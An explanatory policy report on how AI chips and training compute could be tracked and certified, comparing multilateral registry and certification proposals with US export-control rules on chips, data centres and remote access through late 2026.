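# Certifying the Provenance of AI Chips and Training Compute Through Multilateral Schemes

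## AI chips, training compute and what a provenance certificate says

A provenance scheme for AI chips would be an agreement among states to certify where advanced chips come from, who holds them and what they compute. AI chips are the high-end processors that fill data centres and train systems such as ChatGPT. The Nvidia models in common use in 2023 cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, according to an essay published that year in the magazine Asterisk. Provenance means a good's documented origin and the record of who has held it and where. States already run a similar scheme for rough diamonds, the Kimberley Process, in which each member passes its own law, certifies its own exports and reports on itself, with little outside checking. Multilateral schemes of this type for AI chips exist only as proposals.

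### Why governments and researchers want tracking

The demand for certification comes mostly from Washington, and mostly because of smuggling. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had nonetheless brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and this uncertainty is part of the complaint. The think tank CNAS observed in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who possessed a chip after export or what it was being used for. The government therefore applied its controls to all buyers, including harmless ones.

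In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, into the annual defence bill. In Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

Researchers in AI governance want to track chips for more than export enforcement. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the inputs to an AI system. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects made by a few firms, and sellers can withhold them and inspectors can count them. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one place and draws a lot of power. A government that knows where the chips are therefore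 has a fair idea of who could build the most capable models. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that tools built for export enforcement could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

These purposes are less compatible than that suggests, because a state can enforce export controls without the consent of the country it is keeping chips from, while a multilateral scheme needs the consent of the states whose chips it counts.

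### One chip, from designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs its data-centre chips but owns no factory. According to its annual report filed in early 2026, foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make the silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. TSMC then uses a technique called CoWoS to join the processor and its stacks of fast memory in a single package. The supply chain is most concentrated at TSMC, which Epoch AI estimates has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers and essentially all of the CoWoS capacity.

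The record at this stage should be excellent. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove, as the Asterisk essay points out, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced AI chips. But the record is private. Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, publish their inventories in dollars rather than chips, so Epoch AI has to calculate the number of chips from estimates of what each one costs to build. The companies presumably have an exact count, which a scheme would have to require them to disclose.

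Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the product. Server builders, mainly Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, put the chips into machines. The chips therefore usually cross borders inside a server or a whole rack, and the sale leaves a purchase order and a commercial invoice.

Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from a server builder. Others buy through a distributor, which normally passes the goods to a reseller. There are only a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics), but resellers are numerous, often small, and spread over the world. It may therefore be hard to tell from the name on Nvidia's invoice who will run the chip. Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimates that 76% of the company's fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers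 in the United States and Europe.

The paper is thickest at the moment of export. Avellar and Grunewald list what a US shipment should leave behind:

- the export licence, or the paperwork for an exception to it
- an electronic export filing with its own transaction number
- a statement by the buyer about who will use the goods and for what
- an air waybill or bill of lading, plus the carrier's tracking data
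- the warehouse's receiving report and inventory log at the far end

They propose drawing a random sample of chips and checking that all these documents match. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, since people can forge documents and companies can hide behind other companies, and they think following every chip through every sale would not be feasible.

Responsibility for AI chips weakens when they are resold. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they knew that it meant to divert the chips, which means moving lawfully sold chips to a holder, place or use that nobody authorised. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but inspecting its books generally requires its own government's cooperation. A multilateral scheme could provide that cooperation, which is probably the best practical argument for having one.

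Then the server reaches a data centre, which logs its arrival and assigns it a place in a rack. The record trail is weakest at this point, when the chip goes into use. US export records total what a buyer has received over time but do not show what is in the building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general US record-keeping rule does not require an inventory log. Only operators in a pre-approved category, the Data Center Validated End Users, must keep one and report twice a year.

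The last handover is to the cloud customer, who logs in remotely, so the chips themselves do not move. The operator has only a contract, an account and a usage record.

### Training compute is a service

Training is the stage of development in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and it takes the most computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), whereas hardware capacity is the rate at which chips can perform them. An H100 has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If it could sustain that speed for a day, it would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and twenty-four H100s would perform the same number in an hour.

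AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

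A tally of chips in H100-equivalents gives an upper limit on the training compute that a holder could produce in a month. It does not show how much the holder actually produced, or for what purpose. The same machines could be used that month to train one very large model, train a hundred small ones, or answer chatbot queries.

The company that owns a chip also need not be the one that uses it to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent part of it out. Even when a company develops its own AI, its chip holdings don't show how much computing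 power its AI laboratory gets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world total. Much of that goes to outside customers or other parts of the company instead of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

The location of computing hardware also doesn't show where its users are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75% of the computing power in its data set in the United States and 15% in China, but noted that many of these systems serve users elsewhere over the internet.

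Training compute is awkward to certify because it is a service, consumed like electricity, that leaves behind only a model and some logs. Customs officers have no shipment to seal. American law has begun to take this into account. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that can require a data-centre operator to get a licence when it starts using chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The new customer can trigger this requirement even though no chip has been moved or sold.

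### Four claims that a certificate could make

A certificate is a document or digital record in which a named authority vouches for a good's provenance. For an AI chip, the authority could vouch for any of four facts, which need quite different evidence.

- **Where the chip was made.** The factory settles this once, and it never changes.
- **Who holds it.** This changes with every sale. The evidence is a chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held the item from its maker to its present holder. Sellers add know-your-customer checks, which are inquiries into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. A shell company can defeat a weak check, and CNAS reckoned that one typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up.
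- **Where it is.** A chip can move without changing owner. An inspector can go and look, or the chip can help. Attestation is a signed message by which a chip proves its identity or state, using a secret key stored inside it. Location verification usually works by timing such signed replies to servers at known places.
- **What it computed.** This can change from one hour to the next, and no shipping document bears on it.

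Suppose a Singaporean company owns a server full of chips made in Taiwan, keeps it in Malaysia and rents it to a laboratory in China. A certificate of the chips' manufacture, ownership and location could be accurate and still omit the fact that concerns the US government, which is that a Chinese laboratory is using them.

The diamond model fits worst here. A state that issues a Kimberley certificate vouches that the stones did not come from a mine that finances rebels. If that is true on the day of export, it stays true whatever the buyer does afterwards. Hardly anyone disputes where an Nvidia chip came from, but there are disputes over where it ends up and who uses it. Avellar and Grunewald accordingly sort their methods under end location, end user and end use, with no heading for origin. A certificate of destination starts to go out of date as soon as someone signs it, so to be worth much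 it would need renewing for as long as the chip works.

Origin still matters for one purpose, which is counting chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording every high-performance chip at the point of manufacture in a registry of individual chips, their holders and their locations. If the registry listed every chip made, comparing it with holders' declarations would reveal how many chips were undeclared. The comparison would not show where those chips went, and it would miss chips from any factory outside the scheme. At present, the output of such factories looks small. An estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI computing power produced by Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026.

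### The parts of a scheme

A scheme modeled on the Kimberley Process would start with national law. Each participating state would require its companies to make declarations (statements about their own chips, trade or computation) and would make its own declarations to the other members. Based on these declarations, it would issue certificates to accompany exports. Participants would trade only with one another, so a state that stayed out would lose access to the goods. This threat is serious for chips because few places make them.

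Checking is the weak part of these schemes. In peer review, some participating states examine another. An independent audit is stricter because someone the declaring party neither chooses nor pays checks the declarations. Official accreditation alone does not make an auditor independent in this sense, since an exporter that picks and pays an accredited firm still has influence over it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for routine audits by certified third parties and warns that without credible verification a custody system may end up "symbolic rather than operational".

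According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), chip locations could be tracked under the draft Chip Security Act through facility inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals from the chips. These options differ widely in the evidence they give a regulator, and a written assurance provides only the company's own statement.

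Even a strict audit can check only declared chips, because an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a room to confirm that they are there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a register would probably catch diversion on a scale that matters, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. That seems right for chips that were registered and later went missing from their declared location, but such audits would not find chips that were never declared or registered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assigns a large part of the work of finding those chips, the search for unregistered chip factories, to intelligence agencies with satellites and human sources.

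## Proposed international schemes for tracking AI chips

Most of the schemes that researchers have published since 2023 rely on the ability of the few countries that make the best AI chips to refuse to sell them. The schemes differ over who should count the chips and whether outsiders should check the count.

The designers of these schemes looked to aviation, banking and above all nuclear energy. None took the Kimberley Process for diamonds as a model, so the comparison between chips and diamonds is this report's own. *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, mentions the Kimberley Process only as one achievement of a network of states that Canada and Norway started. People keep proposing the scheme for other minerals, but the research institute IPIS objects in *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance challenges*,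 arguing that it hides more problems than it solves.

### Certifying states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the regulation of companies to their own governments. They borrow the idea from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

An international organisation would write minimum standards. Each state would put them into law and set up a regulator to license AI developers, large training runs (for example, those above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Data-centre operators would declare to their own regulator every data-centre chip they had bought, and would report customers who were training the most capable models. The state would then show the organisation its laws and its record of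 enforcing them. The organisation would assess the regulator and would not normally enter data centres. Other states could also assess the regulator, as the US Federal Aviation Administration already assesses foreign aviation authorities.

A state that failed would lose its certificate, and members would stop selling it chips and stop buying products that contain its AI. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments usually need political will to punish a violator, but if the bans were already in every member's law, they would need it to grant an exemption instead. Trager and colleagues concede that this would make the agreement brittle, because the departure of a few large markets, or even one, could set off a cascade that weakened or ended it.

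The design requires little tracking of chips. The international body could follow the location and ownership of hardware, but this is optional. The certificate would certify only that a country has adequate laws and a working regulator, whereas a Kimberley certificate covers a particular parcel of stones. Trager and colleagues note that members' compliance with the anti-money-laundering body's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. A chip scheme could easily have the same problem, with good compliance scores but no way to tell how much smuggling remained.

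The thresholds are also poorly matched, because an operator just under the size limit would not have to account for its chips, yet a customer could use them for a training run big enough to need a licence. A thousand H100s at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is half their 8-bit speed, would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about twelve days. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that total computing speed may be a better measure than the number of chips.

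### Registering chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. It would forbid members to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The agreement would have four phases. In the first, companies would give each chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a register. The second would add a chain of custody and random audits, and the third would add security features on the chips. Members would wait until the fourth phase to cut off states that stayed outside the agency.

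Belfield thinks that a basic register would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These cover the start of a chip's life and several of the largest final owners, but not the server builders, distributors and resellers in between. To address this gap, he proposes holding the last recorded holder liable for any chip that goes missing, which gives every seller a reason to find out who is buying. This should work on a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but a shell company can take the blame and close.

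Belfield concedes that his agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide the world into states that are allowed the chips and states that are not, and look hostile to China. Writing in 2024, he was not much worried about smuggling, because most estimates of its scale were then small. That judgement now looks mistaken. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

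*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes the most demanding design, which is meant to let governments halt the largest training runs. Every manufacturer of qualifying chips would register its factories with an international technical body and report how many chips it made, their specifications and who bought them. A chain-of-custody database would track each chip's owner, location and declared purpose. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits and compare the register with factory output logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records.

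This comparison is probably the strongest check in any of the designs, because a cheat would have to falsify records that belong to several parties with different interests. Its value depends on who sends the inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues would accept inspectors from either the international body or national regulators. Only the first option comes close to an independent audit, because a government that wants to conceal chips can appoint inspectors who will not find them.

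Violators would face fines, loss of export rights and, in the harshest version, loss of firmware updates, chip-design software and electricity. The international body could not impose these penalties itself. It would report violations, and governments would decide how to respond. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that chips are hard to track, because factories make millions a year and anyone can carry them, and that poorer states would need money and technical help to run the checks. They also do not assume the political will exists.

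Their factory reports would also supply the total number of chips made, which the purchase declarations proposed by Trager and colleagues could not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly argues that an international body would probably have to monitor all the relevant chip factories and keep a database of powerful chips to rule out secret data centres.

A more recent idea is to measure computation instead of tracking chips. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) points out that cloud companies already meter and bill their customers by the hour for each chip. But this billing doesn't cover companies that run their own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts financial regulation, which works through banks, with computation on a company's own premises, which passes through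 no intermediary. This gap matters because Google and Meta both own large stocks of chips.

### Starting without a treaty

Two other proposals could begin with much less agreement among states. OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database) would be an international non-profit that keeps a register of AI chips and their owners, open to the public by default. Manufacturers would report new chips, and buyers and sellers would report transfers. A treaty could make this reporting compulsory, but the proposal also includes a deposit scheme that needs only the chip companies to take part. A chip company would pay a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of each chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would get it back in five yearly instalments. OHGOOD would check a random sample of entries, and owners whose entries were wrong would forfeit some of the money. An unclaimed instalment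 would also suggest that a chip had gone missing.

On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, or $400 a year. That seems enough to make an honest company keep its records up to date. It would do less to deter smuggling, since a smuggler could add the $2,000 to the price. According to the proposal, deposits would also be harder on start-ups, which have less cash to tie up.

Before the November 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis studied a register of AI chips run by the United States alone. It found that registering chips at manufacture would be easy, because the government would need the cooperation of only two or three companies. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them. Tracking resale abroad would be much harder. To make one foreign company report a sale to another, the government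 would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly, and thought the Commerce Department bureau in charge had too little money to enforce such a rule.

The United States could register chips more or less alone when they are made, but it would need other governments' help to find out what happened to them afterwards.

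### One chip's passage through a registry

The following example traces an imaginary chip through a hypothetical register that combines OHGOOD's procedures with factory reporting. Italics mark each point where the record depends on someone's word.

1. TSMC finishes the chip, and Nvidia sends its identity number and specifications to the register. This is *Nvidia's word*, though an inspector could compare it with the factory's output logs.
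2. A server builder in Texas buys the chip, and both companies confirm the sale within a week. This is *the word of the buyer and the seller*. Asking both prevents a seller from claiming to have passed on a chip that is still in its warehouse, but it does not help if the two are working together.
3. The builder sells the server to a reseller in Dubai, which declared its true owners when it opened its account. This is *the reseller's word*, plus whatever papers it showed. Nobody switches the chip on, because it is hardly practical for a middleman to install every chip and read a signature from it.
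4. A cloud company in Nairobi buys the server and plugs it in. If the chip supports attestation, it can now prove its identity, and for the first time there is evidence that is not somebody's statement. The chip's address is still *the operator's word* until someone visits or times the chip's replies.
5. The cloud company rents the chip to a start-up in São Paulo and enters the customer and the dates. The customer's identity is *the operator's word*, and the purpose is *the customer's word*. For rentals that look low-risk, the register might hold only a reference number.
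6. Three years later the cloud company sells the chip to a small film studio. The register stops following chips once they reach low-risk owners, and keeps only a note of the sale. That the studio is small and makes films is *the seller's word*.
7. An AI developer buys the chip from the studio. The developer has the duty to put it back on the register, so this is *the developer's word*, and a developer with something to hide has every reason not to give it.
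8. In the sixth year the last owner reports that the chip has been destroyed. This is *the owner's word*, and there may be nothing left to inspect.

OHGOOD's designers would investigate large batches of destruction reports, but they expect few, because the chips are valuable and owners usually sell old ones. However, a false report turns a declared chip into an undeclared one, and by the sixth year the deposit has been repaid, so the owner has no money at stake.

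It is also unclear which government should answer for this chip. An American company designed it, a Taiwanese factory made it, and a Kenyan data centre houses it for a Brazilian customer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that a company's home country often differs from the country where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland have nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place there. Companies based in Vietnam have one position, while four of the activities take place there. Neither being a company's home country nor hosting the work gives a government control by itself. Unless a scheme specifies whether the owner's country or the country where the chip is located should declare it, both might do so, or neither might.

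Double declarations, in which the exporting and importing states both report a shipment, can be useful if a scheme plans for them. The secretariat of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, keeps a database of national import and export reports. *International AI Institutions* lists this as a promising example that people rarely discuss for AI. If one state reported exporting 500 chips to another, and the other reported importing 400, someone would have to explain the missing 100. The method would miss chips that were exported as "computer parts" and appeared in neither report.

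### Objections and replies

Companies are most likely to object on grounds of commercial secrecy. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets. He proposes that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Trager and colleagues would keep international inspectors out of the leading companies. The national regulator would see the sensitive data and act as a firewall between the companies and the inspectors. They admit that states with the most advanced companies would probably still withhold some information that would benefit the public if shared.

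The secrets Trager and colleagues want to protect are mostly know-how, such as algorithms and training methods, which a count of chips does not reveal. Secrecy is therefore a weaker argument against a chip register than against checks on what the chips compute. A public register might still help thieves find valuable shipments, or alarm a government that learned how far behind it was. OHGOOD's designers accept both risks. States will also want to exclude their armed forces. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, which makes agreement easier but presumably means that chips in military data centres need not be declared.

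Other governments have a different worry, which is American power. Nvidia has an estimated 88% of the world market for AI processors, according to TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*. The paper borrows from the political scientists Farrell and Newman the ideas that whoever controls a hub can watch everything that passes through it and can cut others off. A chip register linked to export bans would give whoever controlled it both powers. Recent US policy has not eased this worry. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, dictated who could import advanced chips, how many, and where and under what security they could use them. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the framework, promised a replacement, and then withdrew a planned one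 in March 2026. A government that opened its data centres to inspectors in return for chips would want to know that the offer would survive a change of US administration.

Belfield replies that the export controls already affect the whole world and will continue anyway, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states, including China, a way to earn access. That is a fair point about China, which has little access to lose, but it is less persuasive for a country that can buy chips today. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries and keep a voice for the others. They admit that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or nuclear power. Board seats would change who votes on the standards, but the countries that make the chips could still stop shipments.

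Poorer states might also be unable to afford the scheme. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies for any state that asked. They cite the Kyrgyz Republic, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training after a 2016 aviation audit found problems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that development banks pay for pilot projects in public services such as health, and that regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN carry out checks and settle disputes.

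These replies address the cost of regulation better than the disadvantage of being a small buyer. When Nvidia reportedly drew up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia in 2026, analysts expected the extra paperwork and delay to burden start-ups and new cloud companies most, according to Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access*.

Under monitoring as a service, rich states would inspect their own companies, while poorer ones would let in international inspectors. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that people might trust a sign less if it said the owner of the house had inspected the lift. By that standard, the poorer states' certificates would deserve more trust than those of the United States or China, which have most of the chips.

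Finally, a state could join, buy as many chips as it could, and leave. Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. That is true for competition at the frontier, but it is less reassuring if the concern is a fixed level of danger. A state that left with 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny, in about five weeks, even at only a third of their rated 16-bit speed. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the same chips each year. A register would not prevent any of this, but the remaining members would have a record of the chips the state had declared before leaving.

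## National laws that already require declarations about AI chips

Any of these schemes would need national laws that make companies report on their chips. The United States already has several, all of them export rules. They apply when a chip leaves the country, changes hands abroad or, since November 2026, starts to serve certain foreign customers, so they produce records of transactions but rarely a list of the chips anyone holds.

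### What exporters tell the US government

An exporter applying for a licence declares to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, what it is selling, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Whether it needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advanced chips need a licence anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's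 subsidiary in Singapore, and it has to trace its customer's ownership to know which rule applies.

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule that added these countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and end users, the export classification, the product's name and stock number, its computing power, the quantity and the date. The list has no serial numbers, and a stock number identifies only the model.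 If an exporter reports sending 500 chips to Kuala Lumpur and an inspector later finds 480, the report will not show which 20 are missing, or whether the 480 are the ones the exporter sent.

Exports to some other destinations also need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), this applies to the United Arab Emirates and to two of BIS's other country groups. The government probably expects to refuse few of these sales, but the licence requirement still lets it learn who is buying.

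### The customer's customers

The November rule also covers chips that are never sent to China. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from Macau or an embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

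At their full rated 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about sixteen days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested states should license a training run. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share their workloads over a network, so a company in Shanghai that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below it with each one.

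A test based on what the exporter knows can reward exporters who don't ask. BIS has tried to prevent this by making exporters collect information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

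This is a sensible way to deal with customers who withhold information, but it does less about those who lie. Suppose a Texas exporter sells servers to a data centre in Johannesburg, which rents them to a start-up in Sydney, which trains models for a company in Shanghai. The rule covers this arrangement because it extends to customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. But the exporter's file will contain only the data centre's account of its own checks, which may rest on what the start-up told it. Nobody in this chain is an independent auditor. Katten advises data-centre companies to write audit rights into their contracts, so many audits will probably be private, between companies that want to keep doing business with each other.

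The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products in an online shop. To use the exemption, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exemption depends heavily on someone's word about what they are running.

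Data-centre operators need a licence to start serving a large Chinese customer with chips already on site, even if they are foreign companies that took no part in the original export. They also need one to keep serving any such customer they had before the rule. The deadline for this second licence is 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect.

BIS may not have the legal power to do this. It used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had lobbied for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had still not passed it by mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs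 on AI chip sales to China likely*. If a court sided with BIS's earlier view, the United States would lose its main rule on renting out computing power, which is the one closest to a declaration about training compute.

### Foundries and packagers

The foundry rule applies at the start of the supply chain, where there are few companies to watch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025 as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It requires a foundry to presume that any advanced logic chip it produces is a controlled data-centre chip, whatever the customer says it is for. The foundry can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer meets the conditions for an "authorised" one. Certain foundries and approved packaging companies can also make a formal statement about the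 finished chip's characteristics. US rules call this statement an attestation, but it is a company's declaration, unrelated to the signed messages that chips can send.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a shell company can invent an end user fairly easily, whereas engineers at the foundry and the packager handle the chip design and can see roughly what it is. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the option of relying on a company's statement. A designer must now generally have BIS's approval or qualify as authorised if it or its ultimate parent is in one of the five newly controlled countries, or in any of several country groups that include China. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

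The foundry rule is meant to determine which chips need a licence, and it does not create the public count of chips made that the registry proposals need most.

### The lost inventory rule

US law once required some foreign data centres to keep a list of their machines. In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, an operator that met strict physical and cybersecurity requirements could then receive chips under a general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each shipment. In return it had to keep the inventory logs and file the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald describe. The November 2026 rule abolished the data centre category, but the general validated end-user programme survives.

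The United States now has a rule about whom a data centre serves, but it no longer has one about what the data centre contains. This change is a net loss for a provenance scheme, because an auditor needs the inventory before checking declared chips.

Nvidia is partly filling the gap through contract terms. At the end of November 2026, it said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for reporting which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia can change these terms, and they cover only the customers it selects.

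### Outside testing of chips for China

One US rule does require an outside check. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review, case by case, sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also covers equivalent and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the product, that making more for China will not take foundry capacity away from them, and that the recipient has shown adequate security procedures. An independent third party in the United States must also test the chip to confirm its performance.

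The test can show that a chip is no more powerful than its licence allows, so it can catch a chip mislabelled as a weaker one. But it takes place before the chip is exported, so it cannot show where the chip ends up or what it computes. BIS depends on the exporter's certification for assurance about the buyer's conduct.

Licences are also weak evidence of where chips are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, and that none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. An estimate of China's chip stock based on the licences would have been wrong by several hundred thousand. The government's view of a buyer can also change. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies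 are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required declarations on a far larger scale. It sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

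But BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. Earlier that year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on this non-enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury then warned its clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that they would have to judge for themselves how much risk to take. For eighteen months, a foreign official reading the US regulations would have found a worldwide licensing system that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce.

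This is a problem for any scheme in which each state passes its own law and reports on itself. In 2025, the United States could truthfully have reported that it had such a rule. Other members would have needed to ask how many licences it had issued under the rule and how many companies it had punished.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could require the US government to follow chips after export, but Congress has loosened it considerably since its introduction in May 2025. Its leading House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The original text (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip, and to make licence holders report any chips they learned had been diverted or tampered with. The department could also have kept a national registry of exported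 chips, recording each one's current location and end user, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

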